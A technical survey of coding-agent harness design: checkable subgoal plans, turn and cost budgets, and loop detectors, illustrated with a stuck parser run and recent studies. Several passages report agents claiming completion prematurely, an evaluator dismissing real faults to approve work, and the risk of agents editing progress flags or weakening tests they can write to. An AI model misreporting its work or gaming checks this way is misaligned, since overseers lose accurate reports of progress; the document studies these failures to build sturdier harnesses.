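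The command can also compare a number with a target. Anthropic describes a project in which Claude wrote a cosmology program whose results had to match those of CLASS, an established program, to within 0.1%. The two standard programs in the field typically agree to about that level, so the target was demanding but not arbitrary.

Each item should be small enough to fail on its own. If one item covers the parser, the settings page and the documentation, a fault in any of them keeps the whole item open, and the list doesn't show where the agent is stuck. But items can also be too small. An agent could complete "edit line 212" and "add a condition" without changing anything a user would notice. An item should usually cover a single observable behaviour.

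The harness also has to notice when a completed item breaks again. Let *c*ᵢ(*h*) be 1 if the check for item *i* passes on version *h* of the code, and 0 otherwise. With *n* items, the progress of that version is

*P*(*h*) = *c*₁(*h*) + *c*₂(*h*) + … + *c*ₙ(*h*).

The task is complete only when *P*(*h*) = *n* for a single version. If the harness never repeats a check after it passes, it can mark all *n* items complete even though no version of the code passed all *n* checks. Repeating every check after every edit may be too slow for a list of 200 features, but the harness can repeat a few during the run and the full set at the end.

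The agent should not be able to mark an item as done without evidence. In Anthropic's November design, only the prompt enforces this. The agent that writes the code also changes the "passes" field, and Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that the file format doesn't prevent destructive edits. Anthropic chose JSON because the model was less likely to overwrite it than Markdown. A stricter harness would give the agent read-only access to the list, run the check itself, and save the result with the command, the output and the version of the code. The tests also need to be read-only, because an agent that can edit them can weaken them.

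### The parser run as four subgoals

The original parser run had one goal, to make the failing tests pass. The table divides that goal into four subgoals that a harness could check. The last column shows the result of each check for the run as it stood at turn 41.

**Subgoals for the parser run**

| Subgoal | Check | Evidence to save | State at turn 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | A short configuration file triggers the parse error twice on the original code | The file and both outputs | No such file; the agent first ran the tests after its first edit |
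| Locate the cause | A new test calls the suspected function directly and fails on the original code | The test, the function's name and the output | No such test |
| Repair it | All six tests that failed at the start now pass | The version of the code and the test output | Nine failed attempts, with four failures at best |
| Run the full tests | The project's whole test suite passes on a fresh copy of the code, with the original test files | The version of the code and the full output | Not reached |

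Locating the cause is the hardest of these to check, because an agent can claim to understand a bug without being right. The direct test is to turn that claim into a prediction. Suppose the parser gets its input from a tokenizer, which splits the configuration text into words and symbols but drops quotation marks. A strict parser then rejects the damaged input (signature A), while a lenient one accepts it but returns the wrong value (signature B). The agent could alternate between the two indefinitely, because the fault is in the tokenizer and not in parser.py.

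With the subgoals in place, the agent would have to show that a function in parser.py fails on correct input. In this scenario the function would pass, so the item would stay open. A direct test of the tokenizer would fail, which would complete the item. If the harness also blocked source code edits until the agent had located the cause, the agent could not make its first edit at turn 8.

This check is weaker than the others because the agent writes the test itself. The agent might get the expected result wrong and conclude that a correct function is faulty, and the results from *SpecGuardBench* suggest that this would happen fairly often. Some bugs also arise from the interaction of two functions that each work correctly alone. The harness should therefore treat the bug's location as provisional and reopen the item if repairs keep failing.

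The check for the repair needs to cover all six tests, not just the short configuration file. At least two of the six passed at turn 13. If the agent had taken its file from one of those, the second edit would have passed a check that used only that file, even though the repair was incomplete.

Even if the agent still failed, the list would leave a better record than the original run did. It would show that the agent had edited parser.py nine times without demonstrating a fault in it. The person or agent who took over would know to start by finding the cause.

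### Items marked complete too early

The companies that build these harnesses report that agents often claim success too soon. Lin first asked Opus 4.5 to write a detailed plan for the browser and then repeatedly told it to keep going. It frequently stopped and claimed success when it was far from finished. In a later design, one agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and decided when the work was complete. This agent also claimed to be done too early, which Lin attributes to it having too many roles at once.

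Another problem was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 started to wrap up its work when it seemed to be approaching the limit of its context window. Anthropic addressed this by starting fresh sessions instead of relying on compaction, but the behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5.

A separate evaluator helps, though it can be too generous as well. In early runs of the March harness, Anthropic's evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Its testing was also too superficial. The developer compared its decisions with his own and rewrote its instructions over several rounds until the grading seemed reasonable, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

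The evaluator was still useful in a later demonstration, in which the agents built a music production program. It caught that the generator's recording button switched on and off but recorded nothing. However, the evaluator could not hear the music, so its approval was weak evidence that the music sounded good. When a command can settle an item, running it is safer than relying on the evaluator.

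Checks can also be too strict for the stage of the work. At first, Lin required the code to be entirely correct before every commit. With hundreds of agents working at once, one typing error could nearly halt the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it and get in each other's way. He decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors, and he suggests cleaning up the code in a final pass before release. Strict checks are less of a problem for a single agent, which doesn't hold up others while it fixes its own mistake.

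### Plans that go stale

If a plan written at the start is wrong, an agent that follows it will do the wrong work. In Prabaker and Wilson's talk, Wilson says that the opening session of the November harness could list hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Lin had similar trouble with a planner that did all its work upfront, because some agents went in unproductive directions and could not correct themselves until the next cycle.

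*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) provides controlled evidence from 21,120 SWE-agent runs on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with four models and eight variations of a plan. A standard plan increased the share of solved issues, and regular reminders of the plan could improve results further. However, a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. The agents received these plans in their instructions, so the results may not apply to plans that agents write themselves.

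Lin also warns against a "checkbox mentality". A list of specific tasks makes the model concentrate on those tasks and neglect whatever the list omits. This is a drawback of measuring progress by completed items, and adding items doesn't remove it, because a longer list contains more early decisions that may turn out to be wrong.

In its November design, Anthropic tells the agent not to change the feature list, which makes it harder to drop a difficult item but also harder to correct a mistaken one. In Cursor's later design, planners can revise the remaining tasks whenever a worker reports back. This lets them respond to new information, but a planner could also abandon a hard task without anyone noticing.

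The March harness compromises by deciding on the features early and leaving the technical details until just before each sprint. The planner avoids detailed technical instructions because a mistake in them would spread through all the later work. The same approach suits the parser run. "All six tests pass" remains a valid item wherever the fault is, but "make parser.py accept quoted strings" becomes useless once the agent finds the fault in the tokenizer.

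### The cost on short tasks

Planning adds turns at the beginning of a run, and the model processes their text again on every later turn. Based on the parser run's token figures, three planning turns would increase the total for a 41-turn run from 2,050,000 to 2,332,000 tokens, or 14%. For a run that would otherwise finish in nine turns, the total would rise from 162,000 to 252,000, or 56%. Planning can also save more turns than it adds. In the Ansible example from Sepidband and colleagues, the agent that planned before making its change needed 17 model calls instead of 50.

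With a planner, generator and evaluator, the game maker took about six hours and $200, according to Prabaker and Wilson. Anthropic puts this at more than 20 times the cost of the single agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the cost of planning, because the planner also specified a much larger product. Even without an evaluator, a list of 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours at one feature per session. This assumes 5 to 15 minutes per session, an estimate from the documentation for a package similar to the November harness on PyPI (the Python package index).

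Better models can make some of this structure unnecessary. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The generator then worked coherently for over two hours on the music program, and the whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found missing features in that run, but it was no longer needed for tasks the model could reliably do alone. The planner remained useful, because without it the generator built a smaller application.

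A plan with four checks is enough for a bug like the one in the parser run, without three agents or a list of 200 features. Three of the checks run code that the agent would probably run anyway, and the fourth, a direct test of the suspected function, takes only a few lines. This adds little work compared with making nine edits to a file that may not contain the fault.

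## Turn budgets for a task and for each subgoal

A plan with checkable items shows which part of a task is unfinished, but it doesn't stop an agent from working on that part indefinitely. A budget does, by limiting the turns, tokens, time or money the agent may use on the whole task or on one subgoal. Choosing the limit is hard because successful and failed runs overlap so much in length.

### Turns, money and time

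Most of the budgets in recent experiments count turns, which is reasonable because the number of turns predicts a run's cost well. *TurnCost* (2026) studied coding runs with two harnesses and two models, and found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of the tool outputs accounted for only 4%. Most outputs were short, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens.

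A dollar limit protects the user's account more directly, but the amount of work it allows depends on the model's price, as GPT-4o-mini's long failed runs on one dollar showed. The harness also has to calculate the cost correctly. *TurnCost* estimates that when caching works almost perfectly, charging for all input at the full rate overstates the cost of a run by a factor of about seven. In that case, a harness that ignored the discount for cached input would end a run with a one-dollar limit when it had actually spent about 14 cents.

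Neither a turn limit nor a spending limit helps if a command hangs, because the agent stops taking turns and spending money. A harness therefore also needs a time limit, even if its designers expect the turn limit to end most long runs.

### Fixed caps, and agents that can see them

The simplest budget is the same for every run. In Yang, Lieret and colleagues' *CodeClash* (2025), two agents each write a program to play a game such as poker or tank combat. The programs compete, and the agents revise them before the next round. Each agent gets 30 turns and one dollar per round, and the harness adds a note about the budget at every turn. The agents often ran out of turns but almost never spent the full dollar.

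Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually used 23 turns of its allowance, while GPT-5 and o3 stopped after about 15. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between such differences and the share of games won. Reaching the cap is not a failure, because a program for these games is never finished. The program competes as the agent left it, and the agent can continue working on it in the next round.

A cap does more damage when the agent has nothing to submit at the end. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave command-line agents 120 commands, five dollars and 40 minutes to write a new module in an existing project. An agent that left no file at the required path scored zero. Without a reminder, the agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing, so Ma and colleagues added the number of commands used so far to every tool output.

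They mention this as a design decision and don't report how many more agents submitted a file afterwards. The explanation is plausible, because the basic loop doesn't give a model a count of its turns, so the model can't ration them. A reminder could also make an agent finish too soon, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when its context window seemed to be filling up.

A fixed cap can also look generous and still be too low. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks with descriptions of varying detail. The median run took between 12 and 38 turns, depending on the task, but the first cap of 60 turns still cut off 112 runs. Of those, 108 completed successfully when repeated with a cap of 120.

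The model nearly always solved these tasks, so an unusually high share of the runs cut off were promising. The repeats also started over instead of continuing the earlier runs. Even so, the lower cap would have distorted the experiment, because runs with sparse descriptions took more turns and reached it more often. If a harness applies one cap to all users, those who write short requests could also have their runs cut off more often.

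### Caps taken from past runs

A harness can instead base the cap on the lengths of earlier runs. Pengfei Gao and Chao Peng proposed two such rules in a 2026 study of turn control. One caps every run at the 75th percentile, the length that three quarters of earlier runs didn't exceed. The other starts with a lower limit and extends it once if the agent hasn't finished.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) calculated how the 75th-percentile cap would have affected five sets of recorded Qwen3.6-27B runs. If reaching the cap counted as failure, the cap would have cut cost by 13% to 21% but lowered the solve rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. If the harness instead submitted the code as it stood at the cap, the saving would have been the same and the solve rate would have fallen by at most 4.3 points. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding patches that already worked.

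This is easy to avoid if the harness already saves a copy of the code at each new best result. When the run reaches a limit, the harness can test and submit that copy, even if it reports the run as exhausted.

*Done, But Still Working* also compared the cap with rules based on the state of the patch. Stopping a run the first time its patch passed saved 26% to 31%, and waiting for a second pass saved 18% to 23%. Both rules kept the success rate within 3 points of the original on these runs, but stopping at the first pass lost 3.9 points in a corrected calculation on a fresh set of tasks. Neither rule can end a run in which no patch ever passes, like the parser run, so a harness still needs a limit for those runs.

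Recorded runs can't show how well the rule with an extension works, because the harness sends the agent a message granting more turns at the first limit, and nobody knows how the recorded agents would have responded to it. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the rule live on SWE-bench Verified. They set the first limit at the 25th percentile of run lengths on SWE-bench Lite and the extended limit at the 50th. If the agents had worked as before, about half the runs would have ended unfinished. The rule cut costs by 41.4% on average, but the share of tasks solved fell by 10.7 percentage points, so the agents did not make up for the missing turns by working faster.

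Guo and colleagues tested this rule as a baseline for their own method, using limits drawn from a different set of tasks. A higher percentile would probably lose fewer tasks and save less. But the loss was 8.8 to 13.0 points in all four combinations of agent and model, so it isn't due to just one of them.

### A budget that prompts a review

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, also use percentiles, but only of successful runs, and they calculate them separately for each project. Let *Q*ₚ be the *p*-th percentile of the number of turns in earlier successful runs on the project. The budget for the next task is

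*B* = *β* · *Q*ₚ,

where *p* is high and the margin *β* is greater than 1. With the 90th percentile and a margin of 1.25, a project whose 90th percentile is 24 turns gets a budget of 1.25 × 24 = 30.

Separate turn budgets for each project make sense because run lengths differ between projects. Li and colleagues examined 60 tasks from six projects and found that failed runs on Matplotlib typically took 45 turns, compared with 20 for successful ones. On the documentation tool Sphinx, failed runs took 36 turns and successful ones took 31. A cap of 30 turns would stop the typical failed run on Matplotlib and let the typical successful one finish, but on Sphinx it would stop both. Only ten of the 60 runs failed, so the figures for failures come from very few runs.

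When a run reaches *B*, the controller checks for signs of stagnation and may let the run continue if it still seems productive. With a budget of 30 turns, the controller would review the parser run after six edits and about 1,170,000 tokens, 43% fewer tokens than the run had used by turn 41.

Treating the budget as a prompt for review also keeps it from shrinking each time it is recalculated. Suppose a harness ended every run at the 90th percentile of past successes and then recalculated the percentile from the runs that succeeded. The longest tenth of successes would be missing, so the new 90th percentile would be the 81st percentile of the original successes, and the one after that would be about the 73rd. The cap would keep falling even if the tasks stayed the same. A margin above 1 slows or prevents this, and letting productive runs exceed the budget keeps long successes in the records.

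A new project has no successful runs to base a budget on, and the 90th percentile of only five runs is unreliable. A generous fixed cap is safer until there are a few dozen successful runs.

### Stopping when the agent is confident

Guo and colleagues propose experience-driven early termination (EET), which ends a run based on the agent's confidence in its patch instead of the number of turns. The experience comes from 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in the Verified set. For each task the agent solved, the model summarises the issue, the main steps and the reasons to trust the patch. When the agent starts a new task, EET finds the most similar summary and adds it to the prompt if the match is close enough.

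The model rates its confidence in the patch from 0 to 100 after every code change and test run, and the agent's run ends if the rating is above 90. Some agents, such as Trae Agent, write several patches for each issue and then choose one. EET also rates each finished patch from these agents and stops the agent from writing more if the rating is above 90 or below 40.

The table compares EET with the percentile rule on the four combinations where Guo and colleagues tested both.

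**Change in cost and in solved tasks, compared with the unmodified agent**

| Agent and model | Percentile rule: cost | Percentile rule: solved (points) | EET: cost | EET: solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | −50.5% | −13.0 | −19.4% | +1.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −41.6% | −11.0 | −19.3% | +0.6 |
| Trae Agent, GPT-5-mini | −34.6% | −10.0 | −28.2% | 0.0 |
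| Trae Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | −38.7% | −8.8 | −36.7% | −0.2 |
| Average | −41.4% | −10.7 | −25.9% | +0.35 |

On the shared combinations, EET saved less than the percentile rule but lost almost nothing. The paper's own averages for EET are more favourable, a saving of 31.8% and a gain of 2.7 points, because they include Agentless, which EET helped much more than the other agents. The percentile rule can't be applied to Agentless, because its stages are fixed.

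Part of the reason is that the ratings helped predict whether a patch would pass the hidden tests. Patches rated above 90 passed in 64% to 93% of cases, depending on the agent and model, and those rated below 40 passed in 9% to 14%. But confidence alone was a poor guide to stopping. When Guo and colleagues removed the summaries from Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini and kept the stopping rule, its solve rate fell by 10.4 points, about the same loss as with the percentile rule.

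The savings in the table don't include the cost of producing the summaries. For mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5-mini, the summaries cost $7.10, and EET then saved $3.11 on 500 tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they cost $21.20, and EET saved $10.05. In both cases, the agent would have to work on more than 1,000 tasks before the savings covered the cost. For Trae Agent, which is far more expensive to run, the savings on 500 tasks were about twice the cost of the summaries.

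EET would do little for the parser run. While tests keep failing, the model's rating of its patch should not rise above 90, so the run would continue. The lower threshold could end a hopeless task, but only for agents that write several patches and have already finished one.

### Handing the task to a larger model

Reaching a limit can trigger a switch to another model instead of ending the task. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) run a small model first, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters). A large model, GLM-4.7 (355 billion parameters), takes over when time runs out, or earlier if the small model submits an empty patch, introduces a syntax error or fails the tests. The large model starts from the original code, without the small model's edits or reasoning.

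Zhou and colleagues simulated this cascade with recorded runs of both models on 466 Verified tasks. With a 120-minute limit on the small model, the cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone and solved 73.4% of the tasks instead of 71.2%. The average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6, because many tasks went through two full attempts. That delay may be acceptable for overnight work, but not for a developer waiting for the result.

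The success rate is higher because the simulation uses the benchmark's own tests to decide whether the small model has succeeded. If the small model passes, the task counts as solved, and otherwise the large model's recorded result counts. The cascade therefore solves every task that either model solved, so it can't do worse than the large model alone. Those tests don't exist in ordinary work, and a harness with weaker tests would accept some wrong patches from the small model without calling the large one.

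The results also provide less evidence about timeouts than the title suggests. The best limit was the longest one tried, two hours, which already applied to every recorded run. Shorter limits added no benefit in these runs and stopped the small model on tasks it would have solved. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from trying the cheaper model first and using the tests to detect when it has failed.

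### Whether agents can forecast their own needs

All of these limits come from outside the run or from other runs. An agent that could estimate how much more work it needed could request the right budget, or report early that the task was hopeless. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks from SWE-bench, a box-pushing puzzle, a search task and a simulated warehouse.

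They first recorded each run without telling the model about any budget. Then they replayed the run up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or answer that success within the budget was impossible. If *R* is the amount the run actually went on to use, a range from *L* to *U* that contains *R* scores

*S* = 1 − (*U* − *L*)/*R*,

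with a minimum of zero. A range that misses *R* scores zero. If a run needs another 20,000 tokens, the range from 15,000 to 25,000 scores 0.5, and the range from 18,000 to 22,000 scores 0.8. The range from 5,000 to 15,000 scores nothing, however narrow it is. The formula rewards precision, but only when the forecast is right.

On SWE-bench, the forecast ranges contained the true value between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, but its ranges contained the true value only 30.3% of the time. For every model and every kind of task, forecasts were more often too low than too high, and weaker models tended to be more optimistic.

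The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Yet the forecasts were useful for deciding when to stop. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench. The rule can save tokens even though the models recognized failure late, because it needs only one "impossible" answer, and a model that is wrongly optimistic at most turns can still give one early.

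The rule can also stop runs that would have succeeded. Opus 4.7 wrongly answered "impossible" at 2.2% of the turns it judged in successful runs, the lowest rate of the five. If each turn carried an independent 2.2% risk, a successful run of 20 turns would have a 36% chance of being stopped early. False alarms probably cluster in a few difficult runs, which would make the actual share of successful runs stopped much lower. Anyone who wants to use the rule should measure that share as well as the error rate per turn.

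The forecasts also came from replays. In a live run, asking the model for a forecast at every turn would use extra tokens and might change what the agent does next. Training doesn't yet solve the problem for coding. Fine-tuning raised one small model's accuracy at predicting success in the box-pushing puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. On SWE-bench, a trained model of the same size reached only 28.9% and produced no ranges that could be scored.

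For now, it is better to treat an agent's forecast of "20 more turns" as a lower estimate than as a request to grant. An answer of "impossible" is a good reason to review the run, but it isn't reliable enough to justify ending the run.

### A budget for each subgoal

A budget for each subgoal can show that an agent has used nearly all of the task's turns on one item, which a cap on the whole task can't. Lin and colleagues say a budget-aware agent should be able to divide its budget among subgoals, but they don't test this. The other experiments limit a whole attempt or round, so they don't show whether dividing the same number of turns would help. A fair test would run one agent on the same tasks with the same total cap, both with and without dividing the cap among subgoals.

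The following budget is therefore only an illustration and has not been tested. It allots 100 turns to repairing the parser and divides them among the plan's four subgoals and a reserve.

**A divided budget of 100 turns (constructed example)**

| Subgoal | Turns | Latest turn for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 10 | 10 |
| Locate the cause | 20 | 30 |
| Repair it | 40 | 70 |
| Run the full tests | 15 | 85 |
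| Reserve | 15 | – |

When a subgoal uses up its turns without passing its check, the harness pauses the agent and reviews the run. Suppose the agent uses all 30 turns budgeted for the first two subgoals but wrongly concludes that the fault is in parser.py. Starting at turn 31, it makes the same edits as in the parser run and continues in that pattern. The repair subgoal runs out of its 40 turns at turn 70, so the harness reviews the run then. With only a single cap on the whole task, the agent could continue for another 30 turns.

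Those 30 turns use many tokens because they come last. With the token figures for the parser run, the model would have processed 5,530,000 tokens by turn 70 and 10,900,000 by turn 100, so nearly half of the total would fall in the last 30 turns.

The no-improvement rule would still trigger sooner. In this version of the run, the number of failing tests reaches its lowest point at turn 36, and with *k* = 4 the rule triggers at turn 52. A subgoal budget is more useful when there is no such number to track. An agent that spends 20 turns reading code to find the cause may produce no test results, and then the budget may be the only thing that prompts a review.

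The harness also needs a rule for extensions. A reasonable one is to grant at most ten turns from the reserve, once per subgoal, and only if the progress signal has reached a new best in the last 12 turns. In the example, the agent has gone 34 turns without a new best by turn 70, so it gets no extension. An agent that had gone from four failures to one at turn 66 would get the extension. Extensions should not draw on the 15 turns budgeted for the full tests, or the agent could spend them on the repair and have none left to check it.

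Turns that a subgoal doesn't need should go to the reserve, not to the next subgoal. If the agent reproduces the bug in four turns and locates the cause in 12, it has 14 to spare. Adding them to the repair budget would raise it to 54 turns, and the review would still come at turn 70. If they go to the reserve instead, the review comes at turn 56 and the reserve holds 29 turns. The agent can still get some of those turns as an extension, but it first has to show that it is making progress.

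A review may show that the plan is wrong. In the example, the next step might be to test the tokenizer, which the agent had not suspected and the plan did not cover. The new plan has to fit into the remaining turns. With 30 left at turn 70, the harness could allow five to test the tokenizer, ten for the repair and ten for the full tests, and keep five in reserve. If every new plan came with a fresh budget, an agent could avoid the limit forever by replanning. For the same reason, a subgoal that reopens because its check fails again should get only the turns it had left. An agent should probably get one new plan per task before a person looks at the task.

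The division into 10, 20, 40 and 15 turns is a guess. A harness that records when each check first passes could set the limits from percentiles instead. But if each limit were set at the 90th percentile, one successful run in ten would exceed each limit, and 34% would exceed at least one of the four, assuming they are independent. Keeping that share at 10% would require setting each limit at about the 97th percentile, which takes many more records to estimate. Exceeding a subgoal budget should therefore trigger a quick review, not an automatic stop. A review that takes one model call is acceptable even if a third of successful runs trigger it.

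## Detectors of exact repetition

A turn budget ends a stuck run only when the turns run out, even if the agent has been sending the same command since turn 5. Several coding agents therefore include a detector that compares recent actions and raises an alarm when they repeat. Most of these checks only compare text, so they take little compute and need no tests, plan or extra model call.

### Five patterns in OpenHands

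OpenHands includes a stuck detector that is on by default. While the agent works, the detector checks the history for five patterns:

1. The same action produces the same observation (the tool's output) at least four times.
2. The same action leads to an error at least three times.
3. The agent sends at least three messages in a row without input from the user or meaningful progress.
4. Two different pairs of action and observation alternate for at least six cycles.
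5. Context-window errors keep recurring, which points to a fault in how the harness manages the length of the conversation.

Developers can change the thresholds of the first four rules. In the documentation's demonstration, a user asks the agent to run `ls` five times in a row. The detector flags the conversation after the fourth identical result.

Two actions count as the same if they match in tool name, content and thought, which is the text the model writes alongside a tool call. Observations match if they have the same tool name and content, errors match if they have the same error message, and messages match if they have the same content and sender. The detector ignores event identifiers, timestamps and usage metrics, which would otherwise make every event unique.

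Including the thought makes the first rule harder to trigger. If an agent runs the same useless command four times but introduces it with a new sentence each time, the detector counts four different actions. A model that writes nothing between tool calls would trigger the rule sooner than a wordier one making the same mistake. The observation also has to match in full, so a test command that prints its own running time will rarely produce the same observation twice.

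The detector checks only a recent window of events. If that window contains a user message, it checks only the events after that message. This makes sense in a chat, where a new message may change what the agent should do. In an unattended run, a harness that sends "continue" as a user message every few turns would keep resetting the count. An earlier OpenHands detector avoided this by checking the whole history in automated runs and only the part after the last user message in interactive ones.

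When a pattern matches, the detector can halt the agent. The conversation then gets the status "stuck", which OpenHands treats as final, like "finished" and "error". This status is close to the named results that Macedo recommends. Developers can also query the detector from their own code and respond differently.

### OPENDEV's warning and pause

OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, needs less evidence of repetition and responds in stages. Its harness gives every tool call a fingerprint, a short code derived from the tool's name and arguments (Bui, 2026, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*). Identical calls therefore have identical fingerprints, even if their results differ.

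The harness keeps the fingerprints of the 20 most recent calls. When one fingerprint appears three times, the harness skips that turn's tool calls and inserts a warning to try a different approach. If the agent makes the same call again after the warning, the harness pauses and asks the user to choose "Allow" or "Break". "Allow" permits the call once before detection resumes, while "Break" inserts a message with guidance and resets the loop. The paper's pseudocode omits the warning and goes straight to the pause. The harness tells the user only about the repetition, and a later section covers what else the user needs to know.

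Bui added this rule after seeing agents make the same call over and over, such as reading a file that didn't exist. OPENDEV already had a cap on iterations and a counter for consecutive reads, but Bui found both too coarse. The counter responded to repeated use of one type of tool, so it couldn't distinguish an agent reading ten different files from one reading the same file ten times. Both safeguards also took many more turns to trigger than the new rule.

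The pause backs up the warning because a model can ignore text in its prompt but can't continue while the harness is stopped. That reasoning is sound, but Bui doesn't report how many loops the rule caught or how often it interrupted useful work.

### Three checks in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has loop detection on and no limit on the number of turns in a session by default, according to *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)*. If the detector misses a loop, no turn limit will end it unless the user has set one.

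Google (2025) describes three checks in comments on the code of Gemini CLI's detector, one of which counts repetitions of the same tool call. The declarations don't specify a threshold, but according to a code comment in koda-core, a separate agent library, Gemini CLI's limit is five calls.

Another check looks for repeated text while the model is still writing. It divides the text into fixed-size chunks and reports a loop when the same chunk appears a set number of times, with an average distance of at most five chunk lengths between occurrences. This can stop a model that endlessly repeats a sentence within one reply, before it reaches a tool call. The check skips code blocks because code often legitimately contains similar lines.

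Finally, the harness periodically asks a model whether the conversation is repeating itself without making progress. This is the only check described so far that could recognise different actions as attempts at the same failed approach. It requires a model call, and Google gives no accuracy figures in these comments.

### Nine different edits

The parser run triggers none of the OpenHands rules, even though the agent makes nine edits without fixing the bug.

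**The OpenHands rules on the parser run**

| Rule | What happens in the parser run | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Same action and observation, four times | All nine edits differ, and other actions separate the test runs | No |
| Same action with an error, three times | The tests fail nine times, but never in consecutive turns | No |
| Three messages in a row | Every turn contains a tool call | No |
| Two alternating pairs, six cycles | The failure signatures alternate, but the edits don't repeat | No |
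| Repeated context-window errors | The prompt reaches 90,000 tokens at turn 41, which fits into the context windows of current models | No |

The first two results assume that repeated actions must be consecutive, as in the documentation's demonstration. Even without that condition, the first rule would probably not trigger. The test runs at turns 13, 21, 29 and 37 all end with four failures and signature B, but they would match only if their complete outputs were identical, including line numbers and running times, and the agent introduced each run in the same words.

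The alternation rule comes closest, because the signatures switch between A and B at every test run. A detector that compared only those signatures would count four full cycles by turn 37. At the same pace, the sixth would end at turn 53, after three more edits.

These rules catch identical actions but miss different actions that also have no effect. This is a serious gap because exact repeats were rare in the failed OpenHands runs that Bouzenia and Pradel studied.

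A broader definition of "identical" helps a little. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* lets a developer choose which of a tool's inputs to compare, so two searches that differ only in the number of results they request could count as the same call. It also ignores the order of the inputs. But no such setting would make nine different edits to parser.py match. To catch those, a harness has to count the edits to each file or compare what they achieve.

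If the agent always uses the same test command, OPENDEV's published rule would trigger on the parser run at turn 17, when the agent uses that command for the third time within the 20-call window. The rule would trigger for the wrong reason, because the code had changed before each test. The harness would skip the third test run and warn the agent about repeating itself, leaving the agent with no result for its third edit.

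The invented refactoring run, which ends with all tests passing, would get the same warning. If its tests ran as close together as those in the parser run, the warning would come at the third test run, five before the agent finished. Bui describes no exemption for test commands, though the program may contain one.

In koda-core, the five identical calls must be consecutive, so a normal cycle of reading, editing and testing never triggers its rule. However, an agent could also alternate between two useless commands indefinitely without triggering it. OpenHands covers this case with its alternation rule.

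### Repetition with a good reason

Exact repetition isn't always a sign of trouble. An agent waiting for a slow build may check its status once a minute, sending the same command and getting the same output, "still running", until the build is done. OPENDEV would interrupt it at the third check, and OpenHands at the fourth, unless, in OpenHands' case, the agent's comments varied or the output included something that changed, such as a percentage.

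Cursor users have also run into false alarms. In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a thread on the company's forum, a user of two Gemini models reports the error "Unrecoverable agent model looping detected". A reply calls this a known issue and says that loop detection can trigger incorrectly during long tasks with many changes, but doesn't say which rule caused the error or how often this happens.

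A detector can reduce false alarms by requiring the same result as well as the same call. OpenClaw's *loop detection* documentation describes a guard that does this. After the harness compacts the conversation and retries, the guard aborts the run if the agent repeats the same tool, arguments and result within a set window. Checking at this point is sensible because the summary may omit earlier attempts. OpenClaw's general loop detector is off by default. In the parser run, a guard that compares results would avoid OPENDEV's warning at turn 17, since the first three test runs end in six, four and five failures. It would still flag an agent that repeatedly checks a build and gets "still running" every time.

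Another option is to let the user decide. After version 0.5.0 in September 2025, Gemini CLI added a dialog that lets the user turn detection off for the session when the detector reports a loop, according to Google's *Gemini CLI Changelog*. This prevents further false alarms but leaves the rest of the session unprotected. OPENDEV's "Allow" is more cautious because it permits only one more call, though a user waiting for a 20-minute build might have to click it many times. If nobody is watching, the agent stays paused.

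Avoiding polling altogether is usually better. The harness can offer a command that waits until the build finishes or a time limit expires and then returns a single result. This also saves tokens. With the parser run's token figures, 20 checks starting at turn 21 would require processing at least a million tokens, even if the checks added nothing to the prompt.

### Searching agent code for missing limits

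These detectors all work while an agent is running. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the problem earlier, in the source code of programs that use agents. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a path that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or transfers between agents without an effective stopping condition.

The open-source project Bisheng contains a loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tool calls. When the model requests a web search, the program adds the request and a reply to the conversation and calls the model again with the longer text. The code sets no maximum number of calls and no time limit.

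Their tool, IAL-Scan, searches for such loops without running the program:

1. It translates the code into a common set of facts about loops, model and tool calls, stored state, exits and limits. It supports eight agent frameworks, so it can recognise the same behaviour under different function names.
2. It connects these facts in a graph and finds the cycles, including those that a framework creates without a visible loop in the code.
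3. It keeps the cycles that can repeat expensive calls or make the stored conversation grow, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A turn cap on an inner agent isn't enough if an outer loop can restart that agent indefinitely.
4. GPT-5.5 reviews the remaining candidates and removes those that the code shows to be harmless.

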